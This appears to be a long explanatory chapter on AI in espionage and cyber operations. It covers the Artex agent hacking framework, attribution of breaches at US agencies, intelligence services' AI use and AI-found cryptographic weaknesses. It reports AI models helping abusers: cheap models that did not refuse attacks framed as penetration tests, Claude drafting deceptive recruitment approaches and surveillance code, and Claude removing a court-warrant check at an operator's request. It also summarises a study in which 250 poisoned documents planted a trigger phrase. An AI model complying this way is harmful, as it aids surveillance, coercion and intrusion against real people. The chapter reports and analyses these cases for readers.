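GTG-1002 had to build its own software to coordinate the agents, but less than a year later anyone could download a program that did much the same. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer called "Autumn-27" released the program, Artex, in July 2026 for authorized security testing, and hackers were misusing it by August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer, who denied responsibility for crimes others committed with the tool. No public evidence shows that the Chinese state commissioned it.

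An Artex user types a goal in ordinary language. The program's agents divide the goal into tasks and carry them out with existing testing software. Artex has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one. It works with Claude and GPT, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap DeepSeek models, which did not refuse requests presented as penetration tests. Some attacks went from the first look at a target to privileged access in under three hours.

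Li removed the code from GitHub, a website where programmers share software, on October 8. By then others had copied it, and at least one Chinese company sells a version. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control pages visible online between June and late November. About 90 percent first appeared after Li removed the code. Some pages belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count is a better measure of the tool's popularity than of the number of attackers.

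Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used Artex, including the Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon and the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. (Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for Chinese groups, "Sleet" for North Korean ones, and "Storm" with a number for groups it is still studying.) Storm-0940, which is also linked to China, used Artex against customers of ConnectWise, a company that sells software for managing other firms' computers. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports hundreds of targets and privileged access to some of them. According to the FBI's alert, the campaign gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the copy of the alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, which is the safer reading.

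The most detailed evidence comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which tracked a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda. From October 17, the group used Artex against more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American semiconductor and defense firms. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). That is less than 5 percent, though CrowdStrike may have missed some break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

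Vapor Panda's agents did the planning and routine work while a human operator steered them. During one break-in, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At 28 cents per million, the list price of DeepSeek's V3.2 model in late 2025, that would cost about $390, less than a day's pay for many security experts. CrowdStrike judged that the agents let a small team pursue more targets than it could have handled by hand, and that the group's overall mission had not changed.

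Artex is fast but noisy. Microsoft found that it uses only familiar techniques and by default does nothing to hide its activity, according to Greig's *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026). Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American developer of offensive cyber tools, said its users were "trading off on stealth" and on depth. A spy who wants to read a ministry's e-mail for years would normally avoid a burst of obvious attacks. Artex suits an attacker who has many possible targets and does not mind losing most of them.

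### The breaches at US agencies

In late November 2026, Americans learned that hackers had broken into a system used by U.S. spy agencies. The New York Times published two accounts ten days apart. Other outlets' versions of the second account made the breach sound worse than the evidence supports.

| | November 24 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | One that the CIA and two other agencies use to analyze public information | The same system, the FBI's crime database and the Agriculture Department |
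| Sensitivity | Unclassified information; classified material not at risk | "Sensitive networks"; importance of the breaches unclear |
| Tool | Artex, according to some of the sources | Artex |
| Culprit | Unknown, with early signs pointing to China | Most likely hackers tied to China |

The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of the first account, names the other two agencies as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It mentions the incidents at the FBI and the Agriculture Department but does not connect them to Artex or China. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the second account, in which officials made that connection and were more confident about China.

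Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quotes the opening sentence of the December report, which refers to "sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI". A Jerusalem Post headline changed "sensitive" to "classified", but the Reuters story beneath it did not support the change. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) describes the CIA system as unclassified. Inquisitr produces its articles with AI tools and is a weak source by itself, but the November account agrees with it. The November and December reports therefore probably describe the same CIA breach, and there is no good evidence that the hackers reached classified files.

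Unclassified information can still be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The CIA's system may hold data bought from commercial vendors, and analysts' queries could reveal what interests them. The FBI's National Crime Information Center lets police forces across the country exchange information about suspects, so a foreign service with access could check whether American police were looking for its agents. It is not known whether the hackers did any of this. According to Inquisitr, the attack disrupted Agriculture Department systems that pay farmers, a disruption that would make it harder for a spy to stay hidden.

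Officials became more confident about China between the two reports, but the public evidence did not improve much. The officials all spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not verify the story. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, gave the Times research on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Officials may also have had secret evidence. Press reports also cited the use of Artex as a sign of Chinese involvement, but this is weak evidence because North Korean groups and ordinary criminals use Artex too. The FBI's alert describes criminals who used it to steal the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

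### i-Soon and hackers for hire

Even good evidence that a hacker is Chinese doesn't show whether the Chinese state ordered the attack, because private companies do much of the country's hacking. The best view of this market came from a leak from i-Soon, a security contractor headquartered in Shanghai. In February 2024, an unknown person posted more than 500 of its internal files on GitHub, including contracts, sales brochures and years of employees' chats.

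The files showed that I-Soon sold stolen data and hacking tools to police forces, intelligence offices and the military. Its staff had collected immigration records from India and call logs from a South Korean telephone company. They complained about low pay, and managers worried about debts and entertained officials in the hope of winning contracts. The company was also in a legal dispute with Chengdu 404, another contractor, whose employees the United States had charged with hacking.

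In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals over a large espionage campaign that included attacks on American government agencies, CyberScoop reported. Eight worked for a company called i-Soon and two were police officers. Prosecutors said i-Soon had dealt with at least 43 offices of China's security and police ministries, and charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each e-mail account it broke into. Sometimes an office requested the attack. In other cases i-Soon broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer.

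A company that hacks first and sells later is hard to fit into the theory of proxies. It could count as a proxy under Mumford's broad definition, since it serves a state that stays in the background, but not under Groh's, because the state does not direct the attack. Investigators may find that no ministry ordered the break-in. The arrangement spares the state some of the usual problems with proxies, since an office that pays only for the mailboxes it receives loses little if a contractor fails. But the office cannot control which foreign governments the contractors provoke, and it depends on them to keep their own files safe.

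The market has continued since the leak. In October 2026 ten government agencies from seven countries accused the Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company, of enabling hackers linked to the Chinese government. Their joint advisory, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), draws on evidence from several FBI investigations. The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026) describes a website through which outsiders could read stolen e-mail without having to steal it themselves.

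AI agents could make it more common for contractors to hack organizations before they have a customer. If a break-in takes a few hundred dollars of computing and minutes of an employee's time, a contractor can attack many organizations and find out later which ones interest a buyer. Vapor Panda's list of more than 200 targets would fit such a business as well as it fits a state's orders, though CrowdStrike considers the group state-sponsored.

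### Which clues still work

Attribution usually depends on several weak clues that point to the same culprit. Public tools and AI agents have made some of these clues much weaker.

| Old clue | What it suggested | Why it is now weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Custom software | One group, which reused its own code | Many groups download the same tools |
| Skill | A large, well-funded team | Agents give small groups similar abilities |
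| Language mistakes | The hackers' native language | Models write fluently in most languages |
| Working hours | The hackers' time zone | Agents work at night and on holidays |

The skill shown in a hacking campaign has lost most of its value as evidence that a state was behind it. In the September report, Anthropic describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group who broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in one part of the operation. A few years ago, an investigator might have attributed an operation of that size to a state.

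Hackers could plant false clues long before they had AI. At the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malicious software disrupted the opening ceremony and contained code that pointed to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged this link, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. An AI model trained on public reports about hacking groups could make such imitation easier.

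Investigators lose a recently gained source of evidence when hackers use open-weight models. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 because the groups had to send their requests through its servers, which recorded what the hackers were trying to do and how. A group that runs an open-weight model on rented computers leaves no such record with a developer. If it uses DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek can see the requests, but American investigators have no easy way to obtain them.

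Hackers' targets still offer clues about who they work for. A criminal could sell bank records, but would find few buyers for a Ukrainian drone maker's supplier list. But targets only suggest who benefits, and a contractor may be working for several clients. Servers, domain names and payments are also still useful evidence, because somebody has to rent the computers that the agents use. Behavior can show that an attack is automated. Greig reports that Microsoft considers sudden bursts of varied requests the most durable sign of Artex, though this identifies the tool rather than its user.

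Hackers also keep making mistakes, and their agents leave detailed records that others can find. Vapor Panda intermittently left its control server open to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the group's agents at work. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* describes a similar case from June 2026. Researchers followed servers they already knew about to an unprotected folder containing the hackers' logs, scripts and files stolen from targets in four countries. The hackers' software was derived from public code, which by itself was weak evidence of who they were, so the researchers described them only as suspected Chinese operators.

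Investigators attribute attacks most reliably when they combine different kinds of clues. Microsoft (2026) found that some of the methods in the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic links to GTG-20006 resembled those of Forest Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. But Microsoft attributed the campaign to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. An investigator who looked only at the methods might have blamed the wrong Russian service.

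An intercepted conversation, an informant or a leak such as i-Soon's can identify both the hacker and the customer when technical clues cannot. But governments seldom publish such evidence, because doing so would expose the source. Hall, the Los Alamos spy, avoided prosecution because a trial would have exposed the source of the evidence against him. Without the evidence, the public has to decide whether to trust an accusation it cannot check, and the accused state can easily deny it.

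### Beijing's denials and its accusations against the NSA

China routinely denies that it hacks foreign governments, and its embassy in Washington rejected the allegations about the CIA and FBI systems, according to Bureau of AI's *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform* (2026). Chinese officials also accuse the United States of hacking foreign governments, and their accusations have become more specific.

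In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They pointed to tools that matched leaked NSA software and noted that nearly all the attacks took place during US East Coast office hours, with none on weekends or American holidays. Western companies have often used the same kind of timing evidence against Chinese hackers, and AI agents that work around the clock would weaken it for both sides.

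In April 2025, police in Harbin, China, named three people as NSA agents, accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games that February, and offered a reward for help catching them. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. According to the ministry, the attackers stole data from employees' phones in 2022 and later used 42 specialized tools against the center's network. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the charge, but called China the most active cyber threat to the United States.

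The general accusation is credible, since Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei. The individual cases are harder to judge because the accusers are Chinese agencies and companies that work closely with them, and independent experts have not been able to examine the victims' computers. It is similarly hard for outsiders to judge the claims of anonymous American officials who blame China for the CIA breach.

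Some of China's counterclaims deserve less trust than others. In 2024 the virus center published reports claiming that American agencies had invented Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that the United States accuses of hiding in power, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a war. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had discussed these intrusions with American officials at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Chinese side linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and the Americans took the indirect remarks as an admission and a warning. If they understood correctly, Beijing was disowning an operation in public while letting its rival know who was responsible, much as the superpowers did in the wars of the Cold War.

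## AI tools inside the intelligence services

Spy services use AI in most parts of their work besides hacking. Analysts use models to sort and translate the intelligence they collect. Case officers, who recruit informants, can use them to choose and approach people, and counterintelligence officers can use them to follow foreigners through a city. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had also found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The services reveal little about how well their tools work, so much of the best evidence comes from companies whose models foreign spies have misused.

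### Sorting and translating

Intelligence services collect far more than their staff can read. A language model can translate an intercepted message, pick out the names in it, summarize it and judge whether an analyst should see it.

The CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, including some for translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that future AI "coworkers" would help with basic tasks but "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA expects to have these coworkers in all its analysis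 software within two years. The CIA has not released the AI-generated report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a digest of foreign newspapers or a judgment about a rival's plans, which would be much harder to write.

That summer, CIA director John Ratcliffe reorganized the agency's technology offices to buy commercial products faster and make more use of its data, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," Ratcliffe said, as quoted in DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026).

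| Service | Known or likely uses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Translation, data processing, drafting | Officials' speeches |
| NSA, which intercepts communications | Turning phone calls into searchable text | Leaked documents, now old |
| GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service | Summarizing, searching large data sets, testing their own secrecy | Officials' statements and contracts |
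| Chinese state security | Daily briefings, files on dissidents and religious leaders | Claude accounts that Anthropic banned |

The NSA was using AI tools long before chatbots. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that by the mid-2000s the agency could turn recorded phone calls into rough text and search them for keywords. Collins (2026) reports in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* that the NSA and the CIA are now reorganizing to adopt AI quickly.

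The evidence about Britain is mostly indirect. The campaign group Privacy International collected it in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that their agencies used AI for work "from summarisation to ideation", and to look for ways an enemy could detect their operations. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would host data for the British agencies. In 2025 the government gave a fund that invests in security technology another £330 million over four years. Hosting contracts like Amazon's suggest that an agency has the computing power for AI, but they don't show how the agency uses it.

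The evidence about China is more detailed because some of its officials used an American model. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a local state security bureau that had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The bureau then turned its method into a manual for colleagues, which included a prompt that gave Claude the role of an analyst serving China's national security. A second operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Taiwanese Presbyterians. Its template had a heading for "grab handles", meaning anything the state could use to pressure the person. By Anthropic's account, one office with an AI assistant was producing thousands of these investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts.

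The number of documents does not show whether Beijing learned anything new from them. The users also revealed their target lists to an American company. More careful Chinese services probably run Chinese models on their own computers. In 2025, researchers at the security company Recorded Future concluded from procurement records and patents that the Chinese army was acquiring AI tools for intelligence work, some of them likely based on DeepSeek's models.

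### What analysts miss

Sorting errors are hard to notice because nobody reads what the model has set aside. If a model ranks 10,000 messages and an analyst reads only the top 50, a crucial message ranked 300th goes unread. Translation errors are also hard to notice. A model may translate a code word as an ordinary word, and an analyst who doesn't know the language can't tell. The analyst could ask a linguist to check, but the agency has too few linguists, which is why it bought the tool.

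People also tend to accept a machine's advice too easily, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2024 the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those with more experience did so less. The participants were members of the public, so trained analysts may do better. But an agency that gives every analyst an AI assistant within two years will have many users who know only a little about AI.

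Two articles in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, raise different concerns about AI in intelligence work. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as delegation, in which leaders hand a service the work of observing and interpreting the world. An analyst who passes part of this work to a model delegates it again and, like the sponsor of a rebel group, cannot watch how it gets done. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, worries more about delay in adopting AI and warns that the agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

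### Falsehoods written for machines

Governments have long planted false reports in foreign newspapers, and they can now plant them for AI models to read. Anthropic banned an account that it linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user created a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and published reports written for the state under that name. The user also ran about 300 fake social media accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. An AI tool that summarizes public sources could count the organization, the accounts and the witnesses as independent sources that confirm one another. An experienced analyst could make the same mistake, but would have more reason to check who the sources were.

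Russia's Pravda network, a group of websites with few human readers, published millions of articles in 2024. The company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Academic researchers who ran a similar test that year found a rate of about 5 percent, mostly on obscure questions for which the chatbots could find little else. NewsGuard had chosen claims that the network was known to spread, so the two figures measure different things. The lower rate is still a concern for spy services, which often ask obscure questions.

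An adversary can also try to corrupt a model through its training data. In October 2025 Anthropic and two British institutes reported that 250 altered documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever its input contained a certain phrase. Roughly the same number worked on small models and on others 20 times as large. The effect was harmless, and nobody has shown that so few documents could make a model give a wrong assessment of, say, a missile deployment. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, expect such poisoning to become more likely as AI systems become more valuable targets.

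### Choosing and approaching people

A case officer looks for people who have access to secrets and a reason to share them, then builds relationships with them over months or years. AI can help with most of the writing and research. In the September report's most detailed example, a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic tried to recruit informants to report on Uyghur fighters who had joined Syria's new army.

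The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to find people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. It singled out those with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, where the police could put pressure on them. Claude then drafted approaches in Syrian dialect, translated incoming replies and played the role of an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the deception was convincing. The operator offered money for reports on the army units.

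Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation, but complied with many others. Anthropic describes attempts to recruit people but doesn't report that any succeeded. A fluent message can start a conversation, but informants risk prison or death, so many will want to meet the person they are trusting.

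Other services use models to prepare for hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an Iranian group that gave Gemini, Google's model, a target's biography and asked for a persona that the target would answer. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to look up jobs and salaries at defense companies. Hackers also use models to keep up a friendly exchange over many messages before they send a harmful file. Google found no state group with a "breakthrough" ability in late 2025, but models have improved a good deal since then. In November 2026, DiMolfetta reported that Google was still finding hackers who used AI to impersonate recruiters.

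In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested how well automated approaches work by e-mailing 101 volunteers, split into four groups of about 25. For one group, an AI system looked up each volunteer online and wrote a personal message without human help. In that group, 54 percent clicked the link, the same as for e-mails by human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary spam. Because the groups were small, the 54 percent could be off by as much as 20 points, but the gap between 54 and 12 is too large to be chance. The models tested are now long out of date, and clicking on a link is a much smaller commitment than betraying a government.

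### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea sends people into foreign companies without moving them there. Thousands of its computer specialists, many living in China or Russia, hold remote jobs under false names and pass most of their pay to the state. A typical scheme has these steps:

1. The worker borrows or steals an American's identity, and uses AI to produce a photograph and a résumé.
2. A model suggests answers during the job interview, and software may change the worker's face on the video call.
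3. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper plugs it in.
4. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, so that the employer sees an American internet connection.

Christina Chapman kept work laptops in her Arizona home for North Korean workers, who got jobs at 309 American companies and earned about $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff to spot deception, hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews. His photograph was a stock picture altered with AI, and the company caught him when his new computer began loading malicious software.

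AI also helps these North Korean workers keep their jobs. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of them held technical positions at large companies even though they could not write basic programs or professional English without Claude. North Korea previously needed years to train people for such work.

The workers are state employees, while helpers like Chapman fit the definition of a proxy, though they may not know whom they are serving. The scheme's main purpose is to earn money, but an employee with a password can also steal data. In 2025 the US Justice Department described a worker who had accessed export-controlled files at a California defense contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. An AI company that hires remotely faces the same risk. Meeting every new employee in person is a cheap defense that a face-changing program cannot defeat.

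### Following people

For most of the 20th century, an intelligence officer working under a false name needed a good passport and a convincing story. Face recognition has made working under a false name much harder. The software turns a photograph into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same face produce similar lists, so the software reports a match when the difference is small enough. Suppose an officer visited China as a student under her own name and returns ten years later as a consultant under a false one. Face recognition at the border can match her to the old photograph in seconds, even though her passport has changed.

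Phones reveal whom people meet. If an officer's phone and an official's phone are in the same park every third Thursday, a program that compares millions of location records can find the pattern. A diplomat who leaves the phone at home also stands out, because it goes silent for three hours on those Thursdays.

Tracking officials through phone and camera data does not require a state's resources. In 2018, according to a 2025 report by the US Justice Department's inspector general, a drug cartel hired a hacker who watched the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone data and the city's cameras to learn whom the official met, and the cartel intimidated some of those people and killed others. China's Ministry of State Security has wanted to automate this kind of tracking. Internal memos that The New York Times described in 2023 discuss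 a system that would compile files on people in Beijing's embassy district from cameras, license plates and phone data.

AI has also made such systems cheaper to build. Anthropic found that one consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, had used Claude to build a platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The platform can recognize a speaker's voice after a change of SIM card, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. A foreign officer in Mali would therefore gain little from following the old advice to switch phones often.

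Iranian security units used Claude in similar ways. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, and had Claude analyze 155,216 Twitter posts to pick out 39 opposition accounts. Another built a browser add-on that showed prayer times and secretly collected the identities of social media users. A separate Iranian account worked on a system that combined license plates with signals from nearby phones. Claude refused openly abusive requests more reliably than requests to write surveillance software, because a small piece of surveillance code looks much like any other code.

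### Ten spies among a million people

Tracking a known person is much easier than finding an unknown spy in a crowd. Suppose ten spies live in a city of a million people, and a program examines everyone's movements and messages. It catches 99 percent of spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people. It will flag about ten spies (0.99 × 10) and 10,000 innocent people (0.01 × 999,990), so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a spy.

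| Who is tested | Spies flagged | Innocents flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million people, one test | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| A million people, two independent tests | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 500 embassy staff, ten of them spies, one test | 10 | 5 | 67% |

For half of the people flagged in a city to be spies, a single test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000. A second test helps only if its errors are independent of the first one's, and often they aren't. For example, a journalist who travels a lot and meets strangers will look suspicious in both phone records and messages. Narrowing the group works better, which is one reason to watch an embassy district instead of a whole city.

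A 2012 NSA presentation leaked by Edward Snowden describes a program that searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda's couriers. One version missed half of the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of other people, which would be 99,000 people across the whole data set. The program gave its highest score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job included meeting militants. It had only a handful of known couriers to learn from, and a better model would not remove that difficulty, because confirmed spies and couriers are always rare.

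A democratic service cannot investigate 10,000 innocent people to catch ten spies. A government willing to question, follow or expel them all can use a much less accurate test, and may see the fear this spreads as a benefit.

### Breaking codes

Encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but finding the two primes from their product can take too long to be practical. A mathematical weakness is a faster way to reverse the calculation. AI models found several such weaknesses in 2026, and press coverage sometimes confused them with one another.

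| Announced | What the models found | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of AES, a very common cipher | None |
| November 30 | A theoretical attack, using a quantum computer, on the mathematics of lattices | None in practice, but less confidence in some newer methods |
| December 2 and 5 | Unnamed weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | Real, but officials see no immediate threat |

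Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the July attacks. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains why some are easier to trust than others. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see that it recovers the secret key. The attack on AES only shortens a calculation that would still take too long to run, so experts have to check the reasoning. A computer-checked proof helps, but somebody still has to check that it proves the right statement.

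The December announcement is more serious but gives much less detail. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They also moved up their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods meant to resist quantum computers, from several years away to the first half of 2027. The new weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

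US officials had issued a warning three days earlier. The NSA and two other agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) treated this as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government. The two messages are consistent if the weaknesses are too hard for criminals to exploit but within reach of a rival state. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, took a similar view, calling the discovery new and valid and expecting the threat to remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

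The NSA also listed encryption methods for its contractors to remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. The list does not reliably show which methods the models broke, because the government had never approved any of the listed methods for its most sensitive systems.

### Why old messages are at risk

A spy service can record encrypted traffic today and read it once it finds a way to break the encryption. The Americans did this with the Venona telegrams. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order from June 2026, cites the same threat as its reason for acting quickly.

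The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the danger into a simple rule. Information is at risk if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years it must stay secret, y is the number of years until its owner has switched to safer encryption, and z is the number of years until an adversary can break the old kind. Suppose that an embassy sends an informant's name over an old system, that the name must stay secret for 30 years, and that the switch takes four. The old encryption would then have to hold for 34 years. Upgrading protects only later messages, since nobody can recall the copies that a rival has already stored.

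The British agency wants the most important systems to switch by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The American deadlines for important systems are 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures. Signatures can wait a little longer because breaking one doesn't expose old messages, although it would let an attacker pass off a malicious software update as genuine.

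### Why a state might keep quiet

A government that is first to find such a weakness in an encryption method can read its rivals' messages as long as they keep using that method. If it announces the discovery, they switch. Britain kept its reading of the German Enigma cipher secret for almost 30 years after the Second World War. The NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, in the 1970s, but academic researchers didn't publish it until around 1990.

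Keeping a software flaw secret also leaves the government's own citizens and companies exposed. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows for years without telling the company. It warned Microsoft after losing control of its tool for exploiting the flaw, and in 2017 North Korean and Russian hackers used that tool in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

AI strengthens the argument for disclosure. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a Chinese laboratory with a comparable model might soon do the same, and a secret has little value if a rival is about to discover it. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point when they noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. But the announcement also helps rivals because they now know there is something to find, just as Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible.

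The American government took a middle course, telling everyone to update their security without saying where the weaknesses were. The companies are also withholding exactly when they discovered the weaknesses, so outsiders cannot work out how long American agencies knew about them before the public warning, or whether the agencies exploited them in the meantime.

### Weak legal limits

Most new AI laws leave out spy services. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for national security. Privacy International found that Britain likewise exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its rules, and concluded that they use AI with "few guardrails". That somewhat overstates the problem, because senior judges must approve the British agencies' most intrusive warrants and a commissioner inspects their work. But these safeguards mostly govern what an agency may collect, and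 do less to limit what a model may infer afterwards. For example, a model could combine lawfully obtained travel, phone and bank records to predict that somebody will become an informant.

Secrecy makes the rules that do exist hard to enforce. People rarely learn that an agency's software has flagged them, so they cannot complain. Inspectors who review a few hundred warrants a year also cannot read millions of automated decisions.

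Malian law requires the authorities to get a court order for some of the records that a new surveillance platform uses. At the operator's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part of the software that writes an intelligence file on any phone number. Anthropic banned the operator's account, but this did not shut down the platform, which runs on computers in Mali with a local model.

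## The war in Ukraine and Russia's hired saboteurs

AI has become a weapon in Ukraine, where Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Small onboard computers steer drones into their targets after jamming cuts off the pilot, and software searches drone video for Russian vehicles. Foreign states help supply both armies, and some get battlefield data in return. Elsewhere in Europe, Russia pays people it finds online to burn warehouses and damage railways that help Ukraine, in a campaign that human recruiters still appear to run.

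### Is Ukraine a proxy?

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in April 2022 that NATO was fighting Russia through a proxy. Some Western politicians later used the same word. Boris Johnson, Britain's prime minister when the invasion began, said in 2024 that the West was waging a proxy war, and complained that it gave Ukraine too few weapons. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who wanted a quick end to the fighting, called it a proxy war between nuclear powers in March 2025. As evidence of American aims, supporters of the label also cite Lloyd Austin, then US defense secretary, who said two months into the war that he wanted to see Russia weakened.

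Critics of the term "proxy war" argue that Ukraine is fighting because Russia invaded it, and that it held Kyiv before most Western weapons arrived. The term also suits Moscow, which presents the invasion as a defense against NATO. Few people call Russia a proxy of North Korea, although North Korea has sent thousands of soldiers to fight for Russia, which no NATO government has done for Ukraine.

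By Mumford's broad definition, Western governments are fighting a proxy war. It is less clear whether they also direct Ukraine's forces, as Groh's definition requires. The New York Times reported in 2025 that American officers at a base in Wiesbaden, Germany, had helped Ukrainians choose targets every day. The officers called these "points of interest" so that they could deny passing on targets. Washington also barred Ukraine from firing longer-range American missiles deep into Russia until November 2024. But in August 2024 Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region without telling Washington first. The term "proxy war" describes what Western governments are doing fairly well, but it does little to explain why Ukrainians fight.

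### Arms and money for Ukraine

The United States committed more than $68.2 billion in military aid to Ukraine from February 2022 through June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Security Assistance to Ukraine Since 2022* (2026). Other countries committed about $130 billion through March 2026. The aid began with light weapons such as Stinger missiles and grew to include Patriot air defenses, tanks and support for F-16 fighters. Most of the deliveries were public, whereas the CIA had tried to hide the origin of the weapons it sent to Afghanistan. The US military had found no credible evidence of diversion by June 2026, although inspectors warned that they had limited means of detecting it.

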